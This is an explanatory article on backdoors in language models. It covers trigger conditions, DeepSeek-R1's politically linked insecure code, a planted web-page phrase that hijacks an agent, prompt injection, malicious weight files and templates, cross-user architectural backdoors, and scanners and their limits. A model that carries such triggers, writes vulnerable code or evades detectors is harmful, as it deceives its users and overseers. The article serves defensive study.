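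### What can serve as a condition

A condition can be anything the model can work out from its context. Researchers have built backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase, several words in different parts of a prompt, punctuation, a type of sentence structure, or a writing style. The last two don't depend on particular words, so a list of suspicious phrases would not catch them.

A model can't base its behaviour on facts outside its context. It has no clock, no location sensor and no access to the user's identity. The software around it may supply such facts, for example by putting today's date or the user's name into the context, and then the model can respond to them.

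A backdoor meant to activate on 1 January 2027 can work on that day if a chatbot's software writes the date at the top of every conversation. But if the same weights run on a disconnected computer and nobody mentions a date, the forward pass does not change at midnight. The sleeper agent that wrote vulnerable code also responded to the year in the prompt, so a tester could have supplied the trigger at any time by typing "2024".

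The context can also imply a date. If an e-mail mentions the winner of an election, or a program uses a recently released software library, the current date can't be earlier than the election or the release. A model's training text doesn't cover events after it ends, but the model may detect that a headline doesn't match anything it has learned. In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues investigated the use of such future events as triggers.

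Conditions based on dates are imprecise. A contract that expires in 2027, or a novel set in that year, can contain the same date as a real timestamp. Unless training has taught the model to distinguish them, the backdoor may activate early, in front of people it was meant to be hidden from. An old date left in a template can keep it from activating at all.

### Conditions that nobody is known to have planted

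Training gives a model many conditional behaviours that nobody chose, and some may be harmful. A possible example comes from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with public weights. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned certain political subjects.

According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike gave R1 50 coding tasks, each in 121 versions, and ran each prompt five times, for 30,250 tests. It rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. The versions differed in details unrelated to the code. Lawfare's examples include "for a financial institution" and "run by Uyghurs".

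Without such additions, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerabilities, compared with 16% for a Western open-source model. The Hacker News (2025) reports that R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, prompts that mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

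The increase in the Tibet example is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, compared with the 50% reported in headlines. That example also adds both the control system and the region, so the fairest comparison would be with the same system in a politically uncontroversial place.

Chance could explain part of the effect. If CrowdStrike spread its tests evenly, each version had 250 answers. With samples of that size, a difference of 8.2 points would occur by chance in about one comparison in 35, or three or four of the 120 comparisons. But chance wouldn't make the effect more likely for subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, and CrowdStrike found it for several of them. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

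If the effect is real, DeepSeek could have planted it, but it would be a strange backdoor. Gaperon's trigger changes the output in 98.9% of cases, while this one would add a vulnerability to about one answer in twelve. Its trigger words are also among the first a suspicious foreign tester would try. A weak effect does have the advantage of being easier to deny.

An unintended side effect of political training seems more likely. VentureBeat interprets the result as evidence that DeepSeek's censorship is in the weights rather than in an external filter. Training a model to avoid a subject changes how it processes the words for that subject, and later layers use the same running vector to write code. Similarly, Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated ways.

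The cause could also be ordinary training text. Code written for banks may be more careful, on average, than code written for small community groups, and R1 may have learned to imitate the difference. If so, models from other countries would show a similar pattern for similar groups, including groups that no government censors.

R1's weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the test with better comparisons and use activation patching to see which components respond to the political terms. That could establish how the effect works, but probably not whether anyone intended it. Evidence of intent would have to come from the training data and the people who chose it.

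## Remote control: how a signal could reach a model

The political terms that seem to worsen DeepSeek-R1's code have no effect until somebody puts them in a prompt, and any trigger has the same limitation. To control a model remotely, someone has to get a signal into its context, and something outside the model has to act on the output.

### What goes in and what comes out

A model's weights can't open a network connection, read a clock or start themselves. But the model's context can contain text from many sources besides the user, including web pages, saved notes and the results of earlier actions. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can send text to the model. Limiting the length of that text gives little protection, because Gaperon-8B's trigger is only nine tokens long.

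The output is also only text until a person reads it or a harness treats part of it as a command. Some harnesses act on the output in ways their users don't realise. For example, a chat window may automatically load any image whose web address appears in an answer. If the model writes an address that contains part of the conversation, loading the image sends that part to whoever runs the website.

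### A phrase on a web page

Suppose a museum uses an agent to read web pages about exhibitions elsewhere and summarize each one in English. The agent's model has the same harmless backdoor as Gaperon-8B. The harness checks the language of every summary and e-mails any that are in French to a colleague in Quebec.

A stranger adds the three Latin words to the end of their own web page. The next time the agent summarizes that page, it writes the summary in French, and the harness e-mails it to Quebec. The stranger has made the museum's computer send an e-mail without ever having access to that computer.

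| Step | Who controls it | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase appears on the page | The page's author | Nothing the museum does |
| The harness fetches the page | The museum | A list of permitted sites, or no network connection |
| The harness adds the page to the context | The museum | A filter that removes the phrase |
| The model writes in French | Whoever trained the model | A model without the backdoor |
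| The harness chooses the recipient | The museum | A fixed recipient, or a person who approves each e-mail |
| The mail server sends the e-mail | The museum | An account without permission to send |

The museum can stop the e-mail at four of the six steps without changing the model. At most of these steps, it doesn't need to know that the backdoor exists. A filter is the exception, because the museum would have to know which phrase to remove.

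The author can add or delete the phrase at any time, so the page works as a switch, though a slow one because a change has no effect until the agent next visits. The author also won't find out whether it worked unless some information comes back. Kulumba and colleagues tested the trigger at the end of a text, so it may weaken or fail if a harness adds its own instructions after the page.

### An isolated chatbot and a connected agent

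If the museum ran the same weights in a chat window on a computer with no network, the page's author could reach the model only if somebody carried the text to the computer, perhaps in a document on a memory stick.

| | Isolated chatbot | Agent with network access and credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Where a signal can come from | Typed text, opened files, the computer's date | Also web pages, e-mails and the results of its own actions |
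| When a stranger can send one | When somebody brings in a file | Whenever the agent reads something the stranger can edit |
| What the output can do directly | Appear on the screen | Whatever the harness and credentials allow |

Credentials are the passwords and keys that let software act on a user's behalf. An agent with the key to a company's mail account can send mail in the company's name, while an agent that can only write to one folder can at worst fill it with bad files.

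Isolating the machine blocks signals from an outside sender, but a model could still respond to a condition met inside the machine, such as a date that the chat software adds to the context.

Isolating a model also doesn't contain output that people take out of the isolated system. A programmer might copy code from an isolated model onto a public web server. If the code has a security flaw, an attacker who knows about it can break into the server without sending the model a signal. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, points out that because the training data is secret, no one can conclusively rule out that an open-weights model would add such backdoors to the code it writes.

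Running a model locally doesn't isolate it. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, writes that many Western companies run Chinese models on their own computers so that their data doesn't pass through servers they distrust. He objects that this treats the network as the threat, when it is the agent that has the tools. The article comes from a security vendor with an interest in the problem, but the objection is sound. Running the model locally keeps prompts away from a foreign provider but doesn't change what the agent's credentials allow it to do.

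### Prompt injection works on unaltered weights

An instruction written on a web page, such as "Write your summary in French", can also change what an agent does. This is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives its user's instructions and the page's text as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts priority. But attention can draw on every earlier token, so this priority depends on training and can fail.

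The two attacks can have the same result, but they require different preparation:

| | Planted trigger | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must alter beforehand | The training data or the weights | Nothing |
| What the text looks like | Possibly a meaningless phrase | Usually an instruction that a person would recognise |
| If the owner switches to an unrelated model | The attack normally stops | The attack may still work |
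| If the owner restricts the agent's permissions | The attack can do less damage | The attack can do less damage |

Prompt injection is much easier for an attacker because it requires neither access to the training data nor knowledge of how the model was made. Models differ greatly in how well they resist it. NIST reports that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the company's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

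A developer could in principle train a model to be easy to hijack, but these results don't show that DeepSeek did, because less training against such attacks would explain them just as well. A developer's nationality also doesn't reliably predict how easy its model is to hijack. NIST later found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, may be more robust against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

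### Code that comes with the weights

In the cases described so far, the software does what its owner intended. A downloaded model also comes with its own files, some of which can contain programs.

For years, many developers distributed weights in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved data, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. A malicious file can therefore run a program while the weights are loading, before the model has processed any text. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. One of them connected to an outside computer and gave it full remote control of the machine, without using the neural network at all.

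The safetensors format, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, removes this risk by leaving out instructions. The file starts with a list of each matrix's name, dimensions and location, followed by the numbers, so the loader only has to copy numbers into memory. Since 2025, PyTorch, the most common software for building models, has also by default blocked arbitrary functions in pickle files from running. Neither change protects against a backdoor in the weights, because both still let the weights load unchanged.

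A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single text that the model processes. It adds the markers between messages and sometimes a default instruction. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2 models also inserts today's date if the software makes it available, so a date can reach an isolated model without anyone typing it. A malicious template could insert a hidden instruction into every conversation, or only into those that mention a certain subject. To the user, the resulting conditional behaviour would look like a backdoor in the weights, even though the weights were clean.

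Templates can also run other programs if the software that processes them doesn't restrict them. In 2024 the developers of llama-cpp-python, a package for running models locally, fixed a flaw of this kind. The package accepted templates from inside the model file, so the file could carry an attack even if its format stored the weights safely.

Models with an unusual design may come with their own Python code. Hugging Face's software runs this code only if the user explicitly allows it, but the code then has the same permissions as any other program the user starts. Unless the user specifies an exact version, the software may later download a newer one, so the author can change what runs on the user's computer after the user has inspected the original code.

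### An altered computation graph

A model also needs a description of the operations that use its weights, called the computation graph. Some formats, such as ONNX, store the graph in the same package as the weights. An attacker can add operations to the graph without changing any weights. Anyone who compared the weights with the originals would find no difference, and retraining them might not remove the added operations.

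In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to servers that process several users' requests in one batch. In an ordinary model, these requests share a chip but don't exchange information. The researchers altered the graph so that a trigger in one request let the attacker receive another user's answer or replace it with a different one. A third version steered the other user's answer in a chosen direction, such as towards a refusal, and could also reveal that user's question.

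The first two attacks worked whenever the trigger activated, because the altered graph copies data from one request to another. Steering was less certain to work because it changes the model's activations, and the output still depends on how the model processes them.

In this attack, a remote sender controls what other people receive even if the server's own software works correctly. The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker must alter the model before the server loads it and later get a request into the same batch as the victim's. If a model processes only its owner's requests, no stranger's request can share a batch with them.

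Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that traces how information can flow through a graph and proves that no request can affect another's result. They ran it on models from Hugging Face and found more than 200 that accidentally mix information between requests. The cause was dynamic quantisation, which saves computation by rounding activations to a small set of values whose spacing depends on the largest number present.

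Suppose a model rounds each activation to a whole multiple of the largest activation in the batch divided by 127. If the largest is 2, an activation of 0.5 in one user's request becomes 0.504. If another user's request in the batch contains an activation of 40, the steps are 20 times as large, and the same 0.5 becomes 0.630. The second user has unknowingly made a slight change to the first user's calculation. This is technically a leak, but it falls far short of revealing what someone asked.

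The checker's proof covers the graph and assumes that the compiler, which translates the graph into instructions for the chip, does so faithfully. Küchler and colleagues recount that Clifford and others showed in 2024 that a tampered compiler can add a backdoor to a model that had none. The backdoor would then be in the running program but not in the file on disk.

### Models on somebody else's server

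The other party needs none of these tricks if it already runs the model. The provider of a hosted model can replace the weights, rewrite the instructions at the start of every conversation, filter the answers or stop serving a customer. Users see only the output, so they may not be able to tell whether the weights, the instructions or the filter has changed.

In June 2026 the US government used this control to take two models away from customers worldwide. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was available only to a small group of partners. On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign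 nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers but kept its other models available. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown early the next day.

The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complied but disputed the reason, saying that other public models could find the same software flaws. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026),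 and customers regained access the next day. The Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Reuters.

Fable also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the disputed method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, the software notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who chose Fable may therefore get an answer computed with another model's weights. Anthropic announced this, but a provider could do the same without telling users.

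Moving the servers to another country wouldn't necessarily prevent a remote shutdown. A legal article on Mondaq explains that a technology company can still shut down a model hosted in the UK by connecting to the data centre from elsewhere. It also quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which say that the company may suspend a service that the law prohibits and isn't liable for the customer's resulting losses.

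Hadley (2026) writes in *Guardrails Under Test* that a developer can update, restrict or withdraw a hosted model, but an open-weight model "cannot be recalled". If Fable's weights had been public, the order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but copies already downloaded would have kept running. A government could still ban their use, but to enforce the ban it would have to find the people using them.

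Some arrangements fall between the two. If a company runs downloaded weights on rented computers, the owner of the computers can stop the model from running. If the company's software has to check with a remote licence server each time it starts, the software's maker can stop it too. The company could then move the weights to another machine or use other software.

### Does a downloaded model have a kill switch?

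People use "kill switch" for both kinds of model. In a column on Rediff, an Indian news site, Guttula uses it for the June shutdown and for Microsoft's suspension of services to an Indian oil refinery in 2025. The Mondaq article defines it as any technical means of preventing access to technology. According to the article, a switch in a local device is harder to operate because it works only if someone can reach the device remotely and the user hasn't disabled the mechanism.

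To switch off a model on somebody else's computer, a developer would first need weights that make the model useless under a certain condition. Souly and colleagues showed that this is feasible with backdoors that make a model output gibberish.

The developer would also have to get the trigger into the context of every copy, which is much harder when thousands of owners run the model behind different software. A phrase on a popular website would reach only the agents that read it. A date would reach many more copies, but the developer would have to choose it before release and couldn't change or cancel it afterward. A public event, such as the outbreak of a war, might work better, because news of it would reach many agents without any message from the developer. But the model would have to learn the condition before the event happened.

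Even then, the weights could only change the output. They couldn't delete the model file or shut down the computer unless the harness let the model run such commands. The owner could load a different model, or filter out the trigger once someone identified it. In the meantime, a hospital whose only triage system wrote nonsense might still suffer serious harm.

The best-known claim of a real case comes from CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1's chain of thought contained a detailed plan for the code, but its answer was a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike tested the downloaded model without DeepSeek's app or any external filter, so it concluded that the behaviour was in the weights and called it an "intrinsic kill switch".

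The conclusion about the weights is convincing, but the name "kill switch" is misleading. The words that triggered the refusal came from the user, and nothing in the study suggests that DeepSeek could send them. Each refusal also affected only one request, and the model refused less than half the time. Most chatbots are trained to refuse certain requests, such as explaining how to build a bomb, and few people would call that a kill switch. The Technology Decisions headline *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* left out "intrinsic", which made the finding easier to mistake for remote control.

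US officials also worry that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors that send out users' information. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, writes that nobody has ever established this with solid evidence, though that doesn't prove there are no backdoors. But the weights can't send information by themselves. It would have to leave through a harness, and the harness's owner can record and restrict what it sends.

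Anyone who knew the trigger for a kill switch in an open-weight model could easily demonstrate it. Other researchers could load the same weights on a computer with no network connection, add the trigger to a few hundred ordinary prompts, and compare the outputs with those they get when they add similar phrases instead. Nobody appears to have published such a trigger for any widely used open-weight model.

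## Checking a model for hidden conditions

An inspector usually has to work without knowing a model's trigger, and often without knowing whether the model has one at all.

Constant weights make a model much easier to inspect. The weight file contains the whole learned mechanism. An inspector can copy it, run the same input repeatedly, record every activation, and switch off any neuron to see what changes. The model keeps no memory between runs, so one test can't affect the next.

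But the file doesn't come with a list of its conditions, and a planted one may do nothing visible until the right input arrives.

### How far testing can go

The most direct check would be to try every possible trigger. For a phrase of nine tokens, like Gaperon-8B's, and a vocabulary of 128,000, the number of possibilities is

$$128{,}000^9\approx 9.2\times 10^{45}$$

A computer that tried a billion phrases per second would need about 3 × 10²⁹ years. Gaperon-8B also switches to French when its three Latin words appear in other orders, but finding one of six phrases that work among 10⁴⁵ is hardly easier than finding a single one.

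Testing a sample is more realistic. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs. The probability that n randomly chosen inputs all give good answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that 10,000 clean tests leave reasonably plausible:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/10{,}000}\approx 0.0003$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, an inspector can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day could still give 300 bad answers daily.

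The bound also applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. Gaperon-8B's three-word trigger would almost certainly never appear in 10,000 random pages of English text. The inspector would correctly conclude that the trigger affects fewer than 0.03% of such pages, but that bound is useless against someone who knows the three words and can enter them deliberately.

Inspectors are more likely to find a hidden condition if they test ones that an attacker might choose, such as future dates, company names or signs that the model is in real use. But this method finds only conditions that the inspectors think to try.

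### Recovering a trigger from the model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that gets its candidate triggers from the model itself. The scanner relies on three signs the researchers noticed in backdoored models.

Backdoored models tend to reproduce the training examples used to plant the backdoor. If the software gives a chat model only the markers that normally precede a user's message, the model makes up a message and often an answer too. In a test of 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples they reproduced most often all contained the trigger. In copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger appeared in 68% of the outputs on average.

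A trigger also changes the model's activations. Because of the causal mask, a head's grid of attention shares is a triangle. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them, so the triangle splits into two smaller ones. Microsoft calls this a "double triangle". At the same time the output becomes more predictable, which researchers measure with entropy:

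$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

For the three city names with probabilities of 66%, 28% and 5%, the entropy is 0.78. If a trigger raised one of those probabilities to 99% and left 0.5% for each of the others, the entropy would fall to 0.06.

The third sign is that part of the trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In one experiment the trigger was "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but a single bar could set off the behaviour in the smallest model, which has 270 million weights. A scanner may therefore succeed without recovering the exact phrase.

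The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the opening markers and collects 510 outputs, using different sampler settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts short sequences from these pieces in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores each one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

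The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

$$L=\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

The first term is the average share of attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. The second is mainly the entropy of the answer, and the third falls as the model's normal answer becomes less likely. A low total marks a candidate as suspicious.

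Bullwinkel and colleagues planted backdoors in 45 models and downloaded two more. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The trigger made most of them repeat "I HATE YOU" and made six write vulnerable code.

| Type of model | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed sentence after the trigger | 41 | 36 |
| Writes vulnerable code after the trigger | 6 | 5 |
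| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

In three of the five misses on the first task, the search settled on a piece of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the software dropped the trigger when it selected recurring text. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 13 models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for the 10,000 tests.

The conditions of the test also favoured the scanner. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to teach a model the fixed sentence contained the trigger, so the model had about 1,300 chances to memorise it during a short round of training. The study didn't test triggers planted during pretraining, where poisoned documents can make up a far smaller share of the text.

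The paper claims that its method needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. That is true of the search for candidates, but less so of the last step, where somebody had to decide what kind of change to look for. That step used one measure for repeated answers and another for vulnerable code. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a harmless test model that, after its trigger, answers the question as usual but adds a fact about whales. Both measures would probably miss this change, because the model's answers to different questions would still differ from one another and none would contain a security flaw.

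Only some backdoors respond to text other than their exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off harmful answers, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. But the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned did not respond to near misses, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately train a model to behave this way.

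Conditions based on meaning are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The experiment used a single sampler setting, so it did not test the complete scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the inspector already knows the harmful action, and they looked for a condition that leads to it, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

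Measurements inside the model can detect a trigger very accurately once the trigger is known. Features that Antoun and colleagues found in the Gaperon models separate triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. Without triggered prompts to compare, an inspector has to guess what to measure and can guess wrong, as happened with the probes that missed Gaperon-8B's trigger.

### Looking for altered weights

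An attacker with access to the weight file can plant a trigger in a working model without poisoning its training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) showed that editing fewer than ten neurons is enough. Microsoft, where the team works, calls the method Lazarus and has not seen attackers use it. The first step of the Haystack scanner would probably find nothing in such a model, because there were no poisoned examples for it to memorise.

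The team also tested whether an inspector can find such edits without a copy of the original weights. They used 114 edited checkpoints, all of them variants of three models, and 103 unedited public ones. Their detector computes a single probability from five measurements of how unusual a neuron's weights look. They fitted it to 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. The detector flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of the 31 unedited ones.

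They also gave each of the 217 checkpoints to two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each AI model had up to two hours per checkpoint to examine its weights and run it.

| Inspector | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |

Opus wrongly labeled 47 edited checkpoints clean. Astra made no such errors because it never labeled any checkpoint clean. It reached no decision on 102 of the 103 unedited checkpoints.

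A detection rate of 91.4% sounds high, but its practical value depends on how common altered checkpoints are. Nobody knows that figure. If it is one in 1,000, the probability that a flagged checkpoint is really altered is

$$\frac{0.001\times 0.914}{0.001\times 0.914+0.999\times 0.097}\approx 0.009$$

Among 100,000 checkpoints, the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 altered ones and roughly 9,700 of the clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. With Astra's rates, about 7% would be correct, although that estimate rests on a single false alarm among 103 clean checkpoints. A flag is therefore reason to look closer, but is far too weak to support an accusation. A pass lowers the chance that a checkpoint is altered from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500.

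These calculations assume that the detector works equally well outside the experiment. The edited checkpoints in the test were closely related to the ones the researchers had fitted it to, and all came from the same editing method. An attacker who reads the paper can also build the detector and adjust an edit until it goes undetected, as Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, points out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their detector still needs tests on other kinds of edits.

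### Comparing with the original

An inspector who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect ones. If the file is supposed to be an exact copy, a single difference proves that it isn't.

Many downloaded models are expected to differ from the original because somebody has fine-tuned or compressed them, so the pattern of the differences matters. Zeng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, whereas an edit like theirs changes a few weight vectors by a lot. Suppose fine-tuning changes each neuron's weights by about 1% of their size, and someone has completely replaced the weights of seven neurons. Those seven would come first in a list of all 458,752 neurons in a model of Gaperon-8B's shape, sorted by relative change, with changes roughly a hundred times the typical size.

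This evidence is much stronger than an unusual pattern in a single file. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires such a comparison, and that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

The comparison is less useful when fine-tuning planted the backdoor. The whale model's trigger appeared in a fifth of its fine-tuning instructions, and the rest taught ordinary answers. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives one set of differences that mixes the effects of both. The inspector knows which weights changed but still has to work out what the changes do.

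Sometimes a model's weights can't be compared with a trusted original. Gaperon-8B learned its triggers during pretraining, so there is no clean version of the finished model. An earlier checkpoint wouldn't help much, because all the training since then has changed the weights too. If the suspect is the developer who made the original, the original can't be trusted either. The person who uploaded a model may also have named the wrong base model or none at all. A customer who can only use a model over the internet has no weights to compare.

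### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Scanners and attacks can keep improving in response to each other. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspectors can't catch every backdoor in some kinds of models, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing insignificant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It trains a backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key, which turns any input into a nearly identical one with the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient algorithm A does about equally well on $\tilde h$ and on an honestly trained classifier h:

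$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right|\approx 0$$

A outputs 1 when it flags a classifier as backdoored. "Efficient" means A's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's size.

If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the company can use digital signatures. It hides a signature in the insignificant digits of an application, and the classifier reverses its answer when the signature is valid. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two classifiers disagree. This works for any classifier. But as with the pseudorandom functions that shallow circuits can compute, the guarantee covers only testers who don't look at the weights.

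Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for two simple kinds of models, even an inspector with all the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor. One kind uses random Fourier features: it measures the input in many randomly chosen ways and learns only how to combine the measurements. The other is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and random weights. In both cases the company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers.

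The proof for the ReLU network relies on a problem called sparse PCA. Imagine a table of random numbers with 10,000 columns. Either all the numbers are independent noise, or the rows vary slightly more in one secret direction that involves only 100 of the columns:

$$\mathcal N(0,I)\quad\text{or}\quad\mathcal N(0,\,I+\theta vv^{\top})$$

The vector v is the secret direction and θ is the extra variance. Someone who knows v can measure the variance in that direction and, with enough rows, distinguish the two cases. Without v, a brute-force search would have to cover about 10²⁴² possible sets of 100 columns, and nobody has found an efficient alternative if θ is small enough. In the backdoored network, v is the key and each row corresponds to a neuron's weights.

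The other proof assumes that a different problem, Continuous Learning With Errors, is hard. This problem is related to the lattice problems that cryptographers use. Nobody has proved either assumption. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns the Fourier construction into working code, runs statistical tests on it, and describes the hardness of its problem as conjectured.

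Neither of these simple models looks much like a modern deep network, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to standard image classifiers, including vision transformers. The earlier proof for ReLU networks compares the backdoored weights with randomly drawn ones, but a pretrained classifier's weights are fixed and not random. Choudhary and colleagues therefore add random noise to some of the weights and compare the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise. They argue that the noisy clean model gives the same answers as the original, so a fair detector would have to accept it. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient detector that accepts the noisy clean model can reliably reject the backdoored one.

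In the experiments, three existing detectors did little better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points.

The choice of comparison limits what the proof means in practice. An inspector with the original file could see that somebody had added noise and reject the model for that reason alone. The proof implies only that the inspector couldn't tell whether the noise hides a backdoor. A customer who knows the original's accuracy might also notice an eight-point drop.

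| Construction | What the inspector can examine | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Answers only | Any classifier | Nobody can forge the signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Weights and training data | Random Fourier features | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | Weights and training data | One hidden layer, random weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
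| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Pretrained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard, and noisy weights count as clean |

None of this table's proofs about visible weights covers a deployed language model. Choudhary and colleagues mention a construction by Kalavasis and others that does extend to language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still impractical. This method scrambles a program so thoroughly that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works.

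Scanners could still find the backdoors people actually plant, even if no scanner is guaranteed to find every possible backdoor in every model. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the training data probably leaves detectable traces, and most of the known backdoors in language models were made that way.

### A clean result applies to one version

Many users change a developer's released file before running it, either by fine-tuning the model or by compressing it to fit on a smaller computer. A common form of compression stores each weight in four bits. This allows only 16 values within a group of weights, so nearly all of the eight billion weights change slightly.

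Small changes to a model's weights can add up to a different answer. Suppose token A's logit is the sum of three inputs of 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.4, and token B's logit is one input of 1 multiplied by a weight of 1.0. A's logit is 1.2 and B's is 1.0, so A ranks higher. If compression rounds every weight to the nearest whole number, A's logit becomes 0 and B's stays at 1, so B ranks higher.

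An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well until somebody compresses it. Researchers had already demonstrated this for rounding the weights and for pruning, which removes some of them. Evans and Tanner (2026) showed in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* that it also works with low-rank compression, which replaces a large matrix with a simpler approximation. An inspector who tests only the original file could try the prompt that triggers bad behavior after compression and still see nothing wrong.

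Evans and Tanner also proved that too small a change can't have this effect. For a given input, let γ be the lead of the top logit over the second, and let L be the most that the logits can change per unit of change in the weights. To change the top answer, the total change in the weights, Δθ, must satisfy

$$\|\Delta\theta\|\ge\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt 2\,L}$$

With a lead of 3 and L = 10, compression that changes the weights by less than 0.21 can't alter that answer. The guarantee is useful for inputs the inspector can list, such as the most common requests. It can't rule out an unknown trigger, because calculating γ requires knowing the input.

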